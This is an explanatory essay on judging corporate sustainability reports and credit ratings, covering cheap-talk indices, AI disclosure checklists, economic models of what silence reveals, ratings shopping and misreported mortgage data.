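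Bingler, Kraus and colleagues (2024), in *How cheap talk in climate disclosures relates to climate initiatives, corporate emissions, and reputation risk*, used ClimateBERT to build a cheap-talk index. The model first picks out the paragraphs about climate. From these it selects the ones that contain a commitment or an action, and it then sorts the selected paragraphs into specific and non-specific. The index is a simple ratio:

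cheap-talk index = non-specific commitment paragraphs ÷ all commitment paragraphs

"We will cut Scope 1 emissions by 30% from their 2019 level by 2030" would count as specific, but "we aim to play our part in the transition" would not. The index is the share of commitment paragraphs that are non-specific, so a report with 26 non-specific paragraphs out of 40 scores 0.65. A company can't improve its score just by adding paragraphs with the same mix of specific and non-specific commitments.

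Bingler and colleagues applied the index to large listed companies' annual reports from 2010 to 2020. Companies whose reports contained more cheap talk had faster emissions growth and more negative news coverage. Both comparisons use evidence from outside the reports, which makes them more useful than agreement with human readers would be. But they are correlations across many companies, and one company's report may be vague because its legal department is cautious.

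"Cheap talk" also has a looser meaning here than in economics, because vague promises can be sincere and readers can't always check precise ones. The index is easy to game. In the CDP experiment, GPT-4o-mini invented a 10% cut for the refrigeration company, which made the answer false but also more specific, so it would have scored higher on a measure of specificity alone.

*DeepGreen* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to find green terms in the environmental sections of 9,369 annual reports that Chinese listed companies published between 2021 and 2023, and to judge whether each term was symbolic or referred to a substantial improvement. It then compared the results with an independent agency's environmental ratings to identify companies whose reports suggested better performance than their ratings did. These companies tended to have more environmental penalties.

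Xu and colleagues ran several statistical checks and interpret this as a causal effect of greenwashing, but that may be too strong. Their measure combines the text with a rating, so some of the association could come from the rating alone, since a company with a poor environmental rating may well be fined whatever it writes. The association was also weaker among large companies and those that had built up green assets, so a regulator would learn less from a flag on one of them.

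### A checklist of 64 questions

A model can also check a report for particular facts. In *Using AI to assess corporate climate transition disclosures* (2025), Colesanti Senni, Schimanski and colleagues reviewed 28 frameworks for transition plans, which are companies' plans for moving to a low-carbon business. With advice from more than 50 researchers and practitioners, they reduced these to 64 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the company reports its Scope 1 emissions for the past year. They labelled each question "talk" if it concerned targets or general management, and "walk" if it concerned specific activities that someone could already verify.

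For each question, the tool searches the report for relevant passages and gives them to a 2023 version of GPT-4. The model answers yes or no, explains the answer and names the passages it used. In a trial with 28 experts from 26 organizations, 81% found that it summarized the relevant content correctly without making anything up. Eleven trusted it only partially and three didn't trust it. Some reasonably wanted to compare its answers with third-party data, since a yes means only that the report contains the information. Even "walk" refers to the company's own description of its actions.

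Colesanti Senni and colleagues ran the tool on 2022 reports from 143 companies on the list of Climate Action 100+, an investor group that pressures the world's largest corporate emitters. The tool found answers to 23 of the 64 questions in the average report and 43 in the best. Companies commonly disclosed interim targets and explained how the board oversees the plan. Few linked a larger share of executives' bonuses to climate targets or said they had stopped supporting new fossil fuel exploration.

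Colesanti Senni and colleagues conclude that companies disclose more talk than walk. The pattern holds overall, but three of the seven most disclosed items are walk, including past-year Scope 1 emissions, and two of the six least disclosed are talk. Some questions also suit some industries better than others. For example, an airline has no oil exploration to stop, so a missing disclosure on that question means little.

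They then compared the number of items disclosed with emissions data from MSCI, which sells data and ratings to investors. Companies that disclosed more tended to have lower emissions, both in total and relative to their size. The exception was total Scope 2 emissions, which were higher among companies that disclosed more, possibly because companies that electrify their operations buy more power.

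This fits voluntary disclosure theory better than legitimacy theory, but Colesanti Senni and colleagues call it preliminary, and the results differed between sectors. The finding also doesn't justify judging companies by the length of their reports, because they received no credit for repeating themselves or for vague remarks outside the 64 questions. Every company in the sample was already under pressure from the same group of investors, so the pattern may not extend to companies that face no pressure.

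### More disclosure, less specific text

Companies now report far more than they did when most of these studies began. According to LMU Munich's *Sustainability reports* (2026), Forster, Keil and colleagues (2026, *Nature Communications*) used an open-weight Llama model to search about 9,000 reports from Europe's 600 largest listed companies for 501 indicators. The average number disclosed rose by 52.4% between 2014 and 2023.

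In 2014, companies with low ESG ratings disclosed 39.4% fewer indicators than the top tenth of companies, but by 2023 they disclosed only 6.8% fewer. ESG ratings are an imperfect measure of conduct, for the reasons Raghunandan and Rajgopal give, and the early gap may have existed partly because raters rewarded disclosure. But even if the amount a company disclosed was once a sign of good conduct, by 2023 it distinguished highly rated companies from poorly rated ones much less well.

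Forster and colleagues also found that reported emissions from companies' value chains grew more than fivefold, mainly because companies had started counting more categories. Suppose a company reports 2 million tons one year from business travel and purchased goods, and 9 million the next because it now includes the use of its products. Its actual emissions may not have changed, so an assessor that marked it down for a 350% increase would be penalizing it for reporting more completely.

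*What Sustainability Disclosures Actually Disclose* (Hajin Kim, 2026) describes a study by Kim and four colleagues of more than 15,000 documents from over 2,100 companies in the United States, covering 1998 to 2023. They used language models to score each sentence for specificity, quantitative evidence, promotional language ("fluff") and news that reflects badly on the company. Over time, the average report became less specific, less quantitative and more promotional, even though it contained more tables and figures.

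New reporters with thin reports account for part of this decline, but specificity and quantitative content also fell among companies that had been reporting for years. Experience did little to make reports more concrete. Long-standing reporters wrote more concretely mostly because the companies that started early were different to begin with.

The European and American findings would be compatible even if they covered the same companies. A report that grows from 60 pages with 50 indicators to 120 pages with 75 has 50% more indicators, but fewer per page. An assessor that searches for particular facts will find more of them in the longer report, while one that forms an overall impression has to read through more padding.

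Reports that name a reporting framework aren't reliably better either. Hajin Kim and colleagues compared companies that had adopted a framework with companies that hadn't yet done so. Adopting the GRI's standards was associated with more tables but a lower density of quantitative content. Adopting the recommendations of the TCFD, a task force on climate-related financial disclosure, was associated with less fluff and more bad news. In a separate study described in ECGI's *The evolution of ESG disclosure*, the share of specific information also fell slightly, but voluntary frameworks seemed to improve quality. The two studies don't settle whether frameworks help, and companies that adopt one may already have been better reporters.

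Hajin Kim suggests that companies quickly did the things outsiders could easily check, such as publishing a report or adopting a named framework, and stalled where people disagreed about what good disclosure looks like. A company that publishes 100 vague pages is harder to criticize than one that publishes no report. If Kim is right, outsiders could get better reports by agreeing on exactly which figures they expect on each topic.

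### Which features predicted conduct

| Feature of the report | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of environmental disclosure | Various performance measures, 16 studies | No average relationship (Cho and colleagues) |
| Company-wide figures on set topics | Companies' own environmental and social data | More among better performers (Hummel and Schlick) |
| Incomplete or superficial information on those topics | The same data | More among worse performers (Hummel and Schlick) |
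| Share of climate commitments that are vague | Emissions growth and negative news | Higher share, worse outcomes (Bingler and colleagues) |
| Number of 64 transition items disclosed | MSCI emissions data | More items, mostly lower emissions (Colesanti Senni and colleagues) |
| Reductions entered in a voluntary registry | Utilities' actual emissions | Participants' emissions rose (Kim and Lyon) |

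Specific disclosures were a better sign of good performance than long ones, but the registry shows that a specific figure can mislead if the company chooses what it covers. In Hummel and Schlick's study, the figures associated with good performance had to cover the whole company and meet a published minimum. An assessor should probably give most credit to such figures and little to savings from individual projects, however exact. For emissions, it should also check whether the company counted the same categories as the year before.

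Disclosure of bad news is a promising feature, but it is largely untested in these studies. Hajin Kim and colleagues counted how much bad news the reports contained but didn't compare the counts with fines or pollution. A company might publish more bad news because it is candid or because it has more to report, and an assessor would need outside records to tell which explanation is more common.

The results also don't convert directly into likelihood ratios, since most are correlations or average differences. The studies justify ranking a company-wide emissions total above a page of commitments, but they don't establish how many points should separate the two.

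## What an assessor should infer from silence

A company can leave an unflattering emissions total out of its report. According to a well-known argument in economics, this shouldn't help, because readers will notice the gap and assume the worst. The argument depends on conditions that company reporting rarely meets, but even when one of them fails, an assessor can often estimate how much to infer from the omission.

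### Why silence unravels

Suppose an inspectorate has given five stamping plants safety grades from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), one plant at each grade. A plant can publish or withhold its certificate, but can't alter it. The assessor knows the distribution of grades and gives every silent plant the average grade of the silent plants. If nobody publishes, that average is 3, so the plants with a 4 and a 5 would do better by publishing. Once they do, the average falls to 2, and the plant with a 3 has a reason to publish too.

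| Plants still silent | What silence is worth | Plants that gain by publishing |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 4 and 5 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 1, 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | None |

Economists call this process unravelling. The plants don't have to go through the rounds, because their managers can work out in advance where the process ends. Only the worst plant has nothing to gain by publishing, so the assessor knows that a silent plant is the worst one.

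Milgrom (1981) proved the result in *Good News and Bad News* for a salesman with data about a product, and credited Grossman with essentially the same argument. The result holds for the plants because each can publish its certificate, so it never has to accept an assessment below its true grade. An assessor that is right on average gives grades that add up to the true total, here 15. Since no plant gets less than its true grade, none can get more.

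The argument needs all of these conditions:

- The company has the evidence, and the assessor knows that it does.
- Publishing costs nothing.
- The company can't falsify what it publishes.
- Every company gains from a better assessment.
- The assessor can raise its assessment a little for slightly better evidence.
- The assessor draws the right conclusion from silence, and companies expect it to.

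Milgrom acknowledges that the first condition is extreme. In effect, the buyer must be able to verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", which few readers of a sustainability report can do.

The fourth condition fails when the reader can use the information against the company. Ali and colleagues give the example of a buyer who could prove to a seller how much a product is worth to them, but gains nothing by doing so because the seller would charge exactly that much. Similarly, a supplier may not want its customer to know how cheaply it could cut its emissions, because the customer might then insist on the cut. An assessor can therefore infer little about how clean the supplier is from its silence about costs.

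### Pass marks and short forms

An assessor that only passes or fails companies gives the best ones no reason to distinguish themselves. In *Withholding Verifiable Information*, Shishkin, Titova and Zhang (2026) give an example about a seller and a buyer that also applies easily to suppliers. Quality is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and a customer approves any supplier whose expected quality is at least 0.75. Every supplier above 0.5 truthfully reports "at least 0.5". The average quality of that group is 0.75, so the customer approves them all, including one at 0.55 that it would have rejected had it known the exact figure. A supplier at 0.95 gains nothing by reporting its exact figure, because it is already approved.

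Full disclosure is still possible. If the customer treats "at least 0.5" as exactly 0.5, suppliers above 0.75 have to publish their exact figures to get approved, and the rest fail. So an assessor should give little credit for a range when the company could have published the number. Scoring on a finer scale also helps, because it gives the supplier at 0.95 something to gain from publishing its exact figure.

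Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only a limited number of results. The seller then reports its best ones, and the buyer should assume that every omitted result is no better than the worst one reported. Suppose a plant has had ten inspections, a form has room for three scores, and the plant enters 91, 88 and 84. These average about 88. But if every score from 0 to 100 was equally likely at each inspection, the other seven would average 42, which brings the average for all ten down to about 56. To make this correction, the assessor has to know how many inspections there were, so the form should include a field for that number.

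### When the company may have nothing to show

A plant may be silent about its emissions because it has never measured them. *Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) recounts how Dye (1985) and Jung and Kwon (1988) studied companies that may or may not have evidence and can't prove that they have none. A company with unfavorable evidence can then pretend to have none.

Suppose quality is uniform between 0 and 1, and each company has evidence with probability p, whatever its quality. Let t be the assessment a silent company gets. A company with evidence publishes if its quality is above t, which leaves two groups silent. Companies without evidence make up a share 1 − p of all companies and have an average quality of ½. Companies with evidence of quality below t make up a share pt and average t/2. For the assessor to be right on average about silent companies, t has to equal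 the average of the two groups together:

t = [(1 − p) × ½ + pt × t/2] ÷ [(1 − p) + pt]

Multiplying out gives pt² + 2(1 − p)t − (1 − p) = 0, and the positive solution is

t = (√(1 − p) − (1 − p)) ÷ p

Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and a company has evidence of its quality with probability p = 0.75. An assessor should then rate a silent company at 1/3. Of 100 companies, 25 have no evidence, and their quality averages 1/2. Another 25 withhold evidence that shows quality below 1/3, and theirs averages 1/6. The 50 silent companies therefore average 1/3, and half of them are hiding nothing. An assessor who treated silence as no information would rate them at 1/2, and one who assumed full unravelling, where only companies of the lowest quality stay silent, would rate them at 0.

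| Companies with evidence | What silence is worth | Companies that stay silent |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.41 | 71% |
| 75% | 0.33 | 50% |
| 90% | 0.24 | 32% |
| 99% | 0.09 | 10% |

In this model, the share of silent companies that have no evidence happens to equal the figure in the last column. Even when 99% of companies have evidence, one in ten silent companies has none to withhold.

A company counts as good here if its quality is above ½. With p = 0.75, 25% of good companies stay silent, compared with 75% of bad ones, so silence has a likelihood ratio of 1/3. An assessor that initially gave a company a 50% chance of being good should lower that to 25% if the company stays silent.

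Companies adjust to the way an assessor treats silence, so a harsher rule changes who stays silent. With p = 0.75, three ways of scoring silence work out as follows. The last column is the average squared difference between a company's score and its true quality, across all companies:

| How the assessor treats silence | Score for silence | Companies that stay silent | Their true average | Average squared error |
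|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 0.50 | 63% | 0.35 | 0.052 |
| Draws the right inference | 0.33 | 50% | 0.33 | 0.037 |
| Assumes the worst | 0 | 25% | 0.50 | 0.083 |

Assuming the worst about silence gets every company that has evidence to publish it. The only silent companies are then those with no evidence, and the assessor scores them all 0 when their average is ½. In this example, that makes assuming the worst less accurate than naivety. It becomes more accurate only when more than about 86% of companies have evidence.

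EcoVadis treats a missing document as a missing system, which comes close to assuming the worst. This may be reasonable if the aim is to get suppliers to keep records, but the resulting score doesn't give buyers an unbiased estimate of how a small, poorly documented supplier behaves. If accuracy is the only aim, a harsh rule probably isn't worth adopting. In *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces*, Jiang (2019) cites a result by Hart and colleagues that a reader gains nothing by committing to a rule in advance, provided companies disclose everything whenever doing so is optimal for them.

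In practice, it is hard to estimate p, the probability that the organization has the information, and p differs from item to item. A company almost certainly knows how many of the 300 workers at its plant were hurt last year, but it may never have measured the emissions of the mill that makes its steel. An assessor should raise its estimate of p if the law requires the company to measure the item or if an earlier report included the figure. A company that published its injury rate for five years and then stopped is probably still counting injuries.

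The assessor may also not know how much evidence there is. Jiang gives the example of a new hedge fund that trades privately before it opens to outside investors. Investors don't know when the private trading began, so the manager can leave out the early weeks. Some suspicion remains however long the record is, because it could have been longer.

Longer records earn more trust because a fund with a short history can't produce a long record. Suppose a fund's weekly returns were low, low, high, low, high, high, high. High returns outnumber low ones by three in both the last three weeks and the last five. Jiang shows that in equilibrium the manager discloses at least the last five weeks, even though they include a low return. An assessor should likewise ask why a plant's accident-free record starts in March, and give more credit to a plant that shows ten years with a few accidents than to one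 that shows a perfect quarter.

### When publishing is costly

Verrecchia (1983) assumed that every company has evidence but that publishing it is costly. The cost might be a verifier's fee or the harm done when competitors or litigants use the information. Suppose it equals 0.1 on the 0-to-1 quality scale. Companies below some cut-off stay silent, and their average quality is half the cut-off. A company at the cut-off is indifferent between publishing and staying silent, so the cut-off is 0.2 and silent companies average 0.1. The assessor should still treat silence as bad news, but not as the worst possible news. If the cost is 0.5 or more, no company publishes and the assessor can infer nothing from silence.

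Bertomeu and colleagues let the cost of publishing vary between companies and assume that outsiders can't observe it. Verrecchia's model is the special case in which every company has the same cost, and Dye's is the case in which the cost is either zero or infinite. A company publishes if its quality is at least the value of silence plus its own cost.

Suppose half of companies can publish for free and the other half face a cost of 0.4. Silent companies are then worth about 0.28 on average. Companies that can publish for free do so if they are worth more than 0.28, while the others publish only if they are worth more than 0.68. A mediocre company worth 0.3 will therefore publish if it can do so for free, while a better one worth 0.65 will stay silent if it faces the cost. About seven in ten silent companies come from the half with high costs.

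Cost differences like these help explain why companies sometimes volunteer bad news. Bertomeu and colleagues examined managers' voluntary earnings forecasts and found many negative surprises, which the classical models would rule out. They estimate that disclosure costs are high on average and vary widely between companies.

Companies don't always stay silent when reporting is costly. If a few companies in terrible condition could be hiding among the silent ones, silent companies may be valued so low that all the others pay to report rather than be suspected. Silence about a risk that could ruin a company is therefore more worrying than silence about a routine matter, even if both are equally expensive to report.

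An assessor can treat silence as fairly innocent when a good company in the same position would probably have kept quiet too. It should look for reasons it can confirm independently, such as a very small staff or a close competitor that would benefit from the data. The company's claim that the figures are confidential is weak evidence, because a company with something to hide could say the same. Some real reasons for silence are also stronger for worse companies. Any plant might withhold injury figures for fear of lawsuits, for example, but a plant with many injuries has more reason to do so.

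### How people and language models interpret silence

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested unravelling in the laboratory. A sender saw a secret whole number from 1 to 5 and chose whether to show it to a receiver, but couldn't show a false one. The receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for closer guesses, and senders earned more when the receiver guessed higher. Every sender had evidence and could show it for free, so in theory only senders with a 1 should have stayed silent.

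Senders showed favorable numbers but withheld unfavorable ones, so unravelling was incomplete. Many receivers weren't skeptical enough about silence. Senders' predictions of receivers' guesses were accurate on average, and senders who expected higher guesses withheld more. Suppose receivers guess 2 after silence. A sender with a 1 then gains a point by hiding it, and a sender with a 2 loses nothing. If both stay silent, the hidden numbers average 1.5, so the receivers' guess is half a point too high on average, and neither sender has a reason to disclose.

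The receivers were too trusting when they didn't get repeated feedback. An AI assessor is usually in the same position, because nobody tells it afterwards what a silent company was hiding.

Nobody appears to have run this experiment on language models. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence. It turns old London criminal trials into a game in which the prosecution reveals evidence over three rounds and a model acts as the court. Without instructions on how to update, large models changed their beliefs in the right direction as evidence came in, and those beliefs correlated moderately with the results of Bayes' rule. Small models did worse. But the court eventually sees all the evidence, so the experiment tests how models weigh the evidence they see, not what they infer from missing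 evidence.

Cheng and colleagues also found that large models could follow an updating rule given in the prompt, and that training helped small models do so. People building an assessor may therefore be able to give it an explicit rule for silence, with an estimate of how many companies have the evidence, instead of leaving the inference to the model. Someone would still have to test whether the model applies the rule to a 200-page report that doesn't indicate what is missing.

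Models have had trouble concealing information. *Do LLMs Strategically Reveal, Conceal, and Infer Information?* (2025) had them play the Chameleon game, in which every player but one knows a secret word. The informed players try to identify the one who doesn't know it without giving the word away. In nearly all pairings of models, the informed side won less than 6% of games because its hints revealed too much. The game is too different from company reporting to show how a model would interpret silence, and a company that uses a model to write its report can edit out anything it wants to hide.

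### Hearing from parties with opposing interests

An assessor that can't tell what a company has left out could look for someone who wants the omitted facts known. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) examines whether competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information. A sophisticated reader who knows what information exists and what each party wants may not need competition, because they can draw the right conclusion from one party's silence. Competition isn't generally enough for a less sophisticated or poorly informed reader, but it can make up for some or all of what the reader lacks if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

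According to the economists Gentzkow and Kamenica, the condition for full revelation is that at least one party wants the truth known, whatever it is. At the stamping plant, management would want buyers to know if a year had no injuries, and the union would want them to know if it had four, so someone has a reason to produce the records in either case. A trade association would add little, because it would probably want to hide the same facts as management.

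For an assessing agent with a search tool, one page from the union may therefore be worth more than ten from management and its allies. Critics also choose what to publish, so an agent that read only the union's account could make the opposite mistake. And a critic's opposing interests don't help if the critic has no evidence or can't afford to publish it. A union may know about crushed fingers but is unlikely to have the plant's electricity bills.

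### Penalties that lead companies to say less

Lyon and Maxwell (2011) show in *Greenwash* that punishing exaggeration to get more honest reports can also make companies stop reporting. They model a company with two activities, each of which is either an environmental success or a failure. Managers don't always learn the outcomes in time to report them. They can withhold an outcome but can't lie about it. An activist investigates companies that report a success and nothing about the other activity, and penalizes those it catches hiding a failure. It leaves alone companies that claim nothing.

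The penalty matters when managers know of one success and one failure. They can report both, report only the success, or say nothing, and their choice depends on what outsiders already expect:

- A company that outsiders expect to fail reports both. It gains a lot from the success and loses little by admitting the failure.
- A company with a middling reputation reports only the success and risks the penalty.
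- A company that outsiders expect to succeed says nothing. The success would add little to its reputation, and the failure would do a lot of harm.

In this example, a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0. A company has two activities, each with an 80% chance of success, and its managers have a 50% chance of learning each outcome. If they learn that one activity succeeded and the other failed, reporting both outcomes gives the company a value of 1. Silence gives it a value of about 1.27 if outsiders expect companies with mixed records to stay silent, because outsiders can't tell whether the managers know the outcomes. When the expected penalty is small, the company reports only its success. Once the penalty exceeds roughly half the difference between a success and a failure, the company reports nothing.

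If the managers learn each outcome 90% of the time, silence is much more suspicious and is worth only 0.90. With a heavy enough penalty, the company then reports both outcomes. More generally, when penalties are high enough to stop half-truths, a company with a mixed record stays silent if its chance of success is above 1 ÷ (2 − θ), where θ is the chance that managers learn an outcome. The cut-off is 0.67 when θ is 0.5 and 0.91 when θ is 0.9. Heavier penalties therefore mainly silence good companies that don't know their own record well, and get fuller reports from poor performers that know theirs.

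Lyon and Maxwell cite some evidence for the second effect. Reid and Toffel (2009) found that shareholder resolutions were more likely to lead companies to disclose to CDP if the companies were in environmentally sensitive industries. The evidence that good companies fall silent is thinner, and comes partly from interviews in which managers worried that promoting their good deeds would look self-serving. The model could also help explain why studies of sustainability reports disagree about whether cleaner companies disclose more. Cleaner companies have more successes to report, but when their record is mixed they have more reason to keep quiet.

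An organization has less excuse for silence when it measures its own performance well. Lyon and Maxwell therefore see a case for policies that encourage environmental management systems, which are procedures for tracking a company's environmental impacts. In their model, companies won't adopt such a system voluntarily, because a manager with a failure to hide is better off if outsiders think the company might not know about it. Delmas (2000) found that many US companies avoided ISO 14001, a standard for these systems, because they wanted to limit public access to internal information about their environmental performance.

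An AI assessor that deducts points for exaggeration but not for omissions would act much like the activist in this model. It could instead ask each company which outcomes it has measured and have someone check the answers at a sample of sites, which would make it harder for a company to present a known failure as something it never measured.

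## Credit ratings paid for by the issuer

An assessor that doubts a company's own account can look for an outside opinion. In the bond market, that opinion is a credit rating, which the rated company usually pays for. Credit ratings are a useful case because researchers can check them against whether borrowers later repaid or defaulted.

### How an agency rates a security

A bond is a loan that investors can trade. A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely the issuer (the borrower) is to repay, on a scale from AAA (the safest) through AA, A and BBB down to grades for bonds that often default. Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch dominate the business. Under the issuer-pays arrangement, the issuer pays the agency and supplies much of the information the agency uses.

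To create mortgage securities, a bank buys home loans from a lender, pools thousands of them, and sells investors the right to the payments, a process known as securitization. The bank divides the pool into layers called tranches. If a $100 million pool has a $70 million AAA tranche, the other tranches absorb the first $30 million of losses, so the AAA investors lose money only if losses exceed that. The rating agency therefore has to decide how large the AAA tranche can be. A collateralized debt obligation (CDO) works the same way, but its pool consists of bonds and other debts, which before 2008 often included the riskier tranches of mortgage securities.

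Griffin and Tang (2012) studied 916 CDOs in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* According to their 2009 draft, the bank sends the agency an outline of the deal, and analysts simulate losses on the pool of debts, using assumptions about how likely the debts are to default together and how much investors would recover. The pool is often incomplete at this stage, so the analysts work from projections. The bank and the agency may discuss the assumptions. If they can't agree, the bank can pay a small fee to end the contract and try another agency, but it usually needs a rating, because offering documents typically make particular ratings a condition of the sale.

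The banks also had free access to the agencies' software, so they often knew the likely result before they asked for a rating. A supplier that can run its file through its assessor's model is in a similar position and can keep revising the file until the score is high enough.

### What changed when S&P began charging issuers

Moody's began charging issuers in 1970, but S&P charged investors until July 1974. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) used this gap as a natural experiment, comparing the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. If companies had become safer, both agencies' ratings should have risen.

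While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. Jiang and colleagues estimate that the average increase was about 20% of a rating category, equivalent to one bond in five moving up a full category. The increase lowered a bond's interest rate by about a tenth of a percentage point and saved the issuer about $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars.

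The study doesn't show that S&P's earlier ratings were more accurate, since S&P may have been too strict before. But the increase occurred only among bonds that were likely to bring in higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating. A general correction for strictness wouldn't have been limited to those bonds. The fee arrangements weren't randomly assigned, unlike those in a later experiment with pollution auditors, but the comparison with Moody's ratings of the same bonds rules out many other explanations.

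Companies may also learn over time how to deal with a rater. *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?* (Mählmann, 2011) found that companies with longer agency relationships had better ratings than otherwise similar companies, but did not default less often. The benefit was larger for companies with more reason to game the information they supplied or to pressure the agency. Investors seem to have noticed, because they demanded a discount on these companies' bonds.

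### Adjustments beyond the agency's model

Griffin and Tang could see both what one agency's model recommended for each CDO and what the agency approved. In 84% of cases, the approved AAA tranche was larger than the model implied. On average, the adjustments increased the AAA tranche by 12.1% of the deal's total value, or about $12 million for a $100 million CDO.

The agency made its largest adjustments to the CDOs with the least favorable model results. In the fifth of CDOs with the smallest AAA tranches under the model, those tranches averaged 42.6% of the deal, and the agency added another 26.8%. In the fifth with the largest, the model's figure was about 85%, and the agency added almost nothing. As a result, AAA tranches were similar in size across deals with very different model results, and investors learned less about how the deals differed.

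Griffin and Tang found that CDOs with larger adjustments later had more severe downgrades. If the analysts had been correcting for something the model missed, which can be a good reason to depart from it, the adjusted CDOs should have held up as well as others with the same rating. The managers' experience and protections such as insurance didn't explain the adjustments either. In the 2009 draft, Griffin and Tang estimated that the average AAA tranche would have been rated BBB if the agency had followed its own model and default standards.

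This doesn't prove that anyone knowingly sold a rating. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) examined more than two million emails and found little direct evidence of misconduct beyond a few embarrassing messages. An analyst who knows how large a tranche the client needs may simply find the arguments for that size more convincing. A firm that lets its staff override an AI assessor should record every override. If 84% of the changes favored the client, the firm would have a warning long before it knew any outcomes.

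### Ratings shopping

Published credit ratings can be too favorable even when no agency inflates them. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) models a market in which an agency shows the issuer its proposed rating, and the issuer pays only if it wants the rating published. An issuer can therefore approach two agencies and publish only the better rating, a practice called ratings shopping.

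Suppose both ratings are unbiased, with independent, normally distributed errors X and Y that have the same standard deviation, σ. The higher of two numbers equals their average plus half the distance between them:

max(X, Y) = (X + Y)/2 + |X − Y|/2

Over many bonds, (X + Y)/2 averages zero. The difference X − Y has a standard deviation of √2σ, and the absolute value of a normal variable with mean zero averages √(2/π) times its standard deviation. The published rating is therefore too high by an average of

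½ × √(2/π) × √2σ = σ/√π ≈ 0.56σ

Neither agency has been dishonest, and every published rating is one an agency gave. But if the standard deviation is one notch on the rating scale, published ratings are on average more than half a notch too high.

| What the investor relies on | Average error | Typical error (root mean square) |
|---|---|---|
| One rating, from an agency chosen in advance | 0 | 1.00σ |
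| The higher of two, at face value | +0.56σ | 1.00σ |
| The higher of two, minus 0.56σ | 0 | 0.83σ |
| The average of both | 0 | 0.71σ |

For a single bond, the higher of two ratings is typically no further from the truth than one rating chosen in advance. The harm occurs in a portfolio, where independent errors largely cancel out but the upward bias from choosing the higher rating doesn't. An investor who knows that the issuer chose the higher of two ratings can correct for this bias and judge the bonds more accurately than with one rating chosen in advance, though less accurately than with both.

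The bias grows with the noise in the ratings, so shopping raises ratings most for securities that are hard to assess. Bolton and colleagues cite a 2009 model by Skreta and Veldkamp in which this happens when agencies report truthfully to a naive audience. The bias also grows with the number of attempts, reaching 0.85 standard deviations for the best of three and 1.54 for the best of ten. If an AI assessor's scores for the same file vary randomly with a standard deviation of five points, a company that runs it ten times and submits the best score gains almost eight points on average.

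To correct for this, the reader needs to know how many ratings the issuer obtained. *Opacity, Credit Rating Shopping and Bias* points out that if investors can't tell whether an unpublished rating exists, the issuer can hide bad ones without investors assuming the worst. A plant can likewise hide bad emissions data if outsiders can't tell whether it measured its emissions.

Bolton and colleagues find that two competing agencies can serve investors worse than a monopoly, even though two ratings contain more information than one. In their model, some investors allow for the issuer's incentives, while others take ratings at face value. A second agency gives issuers another chance to get a rating that impresses the trusting investors. They also cite Becker and Milbourn, who found that the quality of corporate bond ratings fell as competition from Fitch increased.

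In 2008 New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, reached an agreement with the three large agencies under which issuers would pay upfront, whatever the result. In the model, this removes the agency's incentive to inflate ratings, but issuers can still shop for the best rating unless every rating they request becomes public. Upfront fees may also weaken an agency's incentive to invest in accuracy. For an AI assessor, the equivalent of mandatory disclosure would be to log every run and report all the scores.

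Shopping doesn't fully explain what happened with CDOs, however. *Rating Shopping or Catering?* reports that AAA tranches rated by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those rated by only one. If shopping were the whole explanation, the tranches with two ratings should have been safer, because they had passed both agencies' tests. The agencies made upward adjustments when their competitor used more lenient assumptions, which suggests that they were adapting to each other to win business. Two favorable opinions from assessors competing for the same client should therefore count for less than two independent ones.

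### False loan data

A careful rater can still go wrong if the data are false. Piskorski, Seru and Witkin (2015), in *Asset Quality Misrepresentation by Financial Intermediaries*, found that sellers of mortgage securities gave investors false information about the borrower's housing equity in 7–14% of the underlying loans. Housing equity is the part of the home's value that the borrower doesn't owe to a lender. Suppose a $200,000 home has a $160,000 mortgage and a second loan of $40,000. If the seller leaves out the second loan, the borrower appears to have 20% equity but has none.

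The misreported loans defaulted 70% more often than similar loans. The false information probably entered late in the chain between lender and investor. It turned up in securities from all the reputable sellers, so an assessor couldn't have avoided it by trusting only them.

Researchers dispute how much this mattered for the financial crisis. Piskorski and colleagues report severe losses among investors who held the affected securities. The Atlanta Fed's *Asset-Quality Misrepresentation as a Factor in the Financial Crisis* (2013), responding to an earlier version of the study, argues that any deception had little or no effect on investors' decisions. The effect on the average pool also seems modest. If 14% of loans default 70% more often than they otherwise would, a pool with 100 expected defaults has about 110. That increase is worth catching, but it is small compared with models' errors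 on loan data that may have been entirely accurate.

### Why models fitted to past loans failed

Before securitization became common, a lender usually kept the loans it made and lost money if borrowers defaulted, so it had good reason to collect what economists call soft information, which an outsider can't verify. A loan officer might notice that an applicant's job was insecure or that an appraiser had exaggerated the value of the house. Hard information, such as a credit score or the size of the loan relative to the home's value, is easy to pass on to a buyer of the loan.

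When a lender sells its loans, investors set the price by the borrower characteristics the lender reports, because that is all they can see. Checking an applicant's job costs the lender money and doesn't raise that price. Rajan, Seru and Vig (2015) argue in *The failure of models that predict failure* that lenders who plan to sell their loans make ones that look good on the reported characteristics, even if unreported ones point to a worse borrower.

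Suppose 100 applicants have identical credit scores and deposits. Eighty of them have a 5% chance of defaulting, and the other 20, whose problems a loan officer could detect, have a 40% chance. A lender that keeps its loans turns down those 20, and 5% of its loans default. A lender that sells its loans accepts everyone, and 12% default. A statistical model fitted to the first lender's loans would predict 5% for both lenders. The same credit score goes with a higher risk at the second lender, even though nobody has falsified a score.

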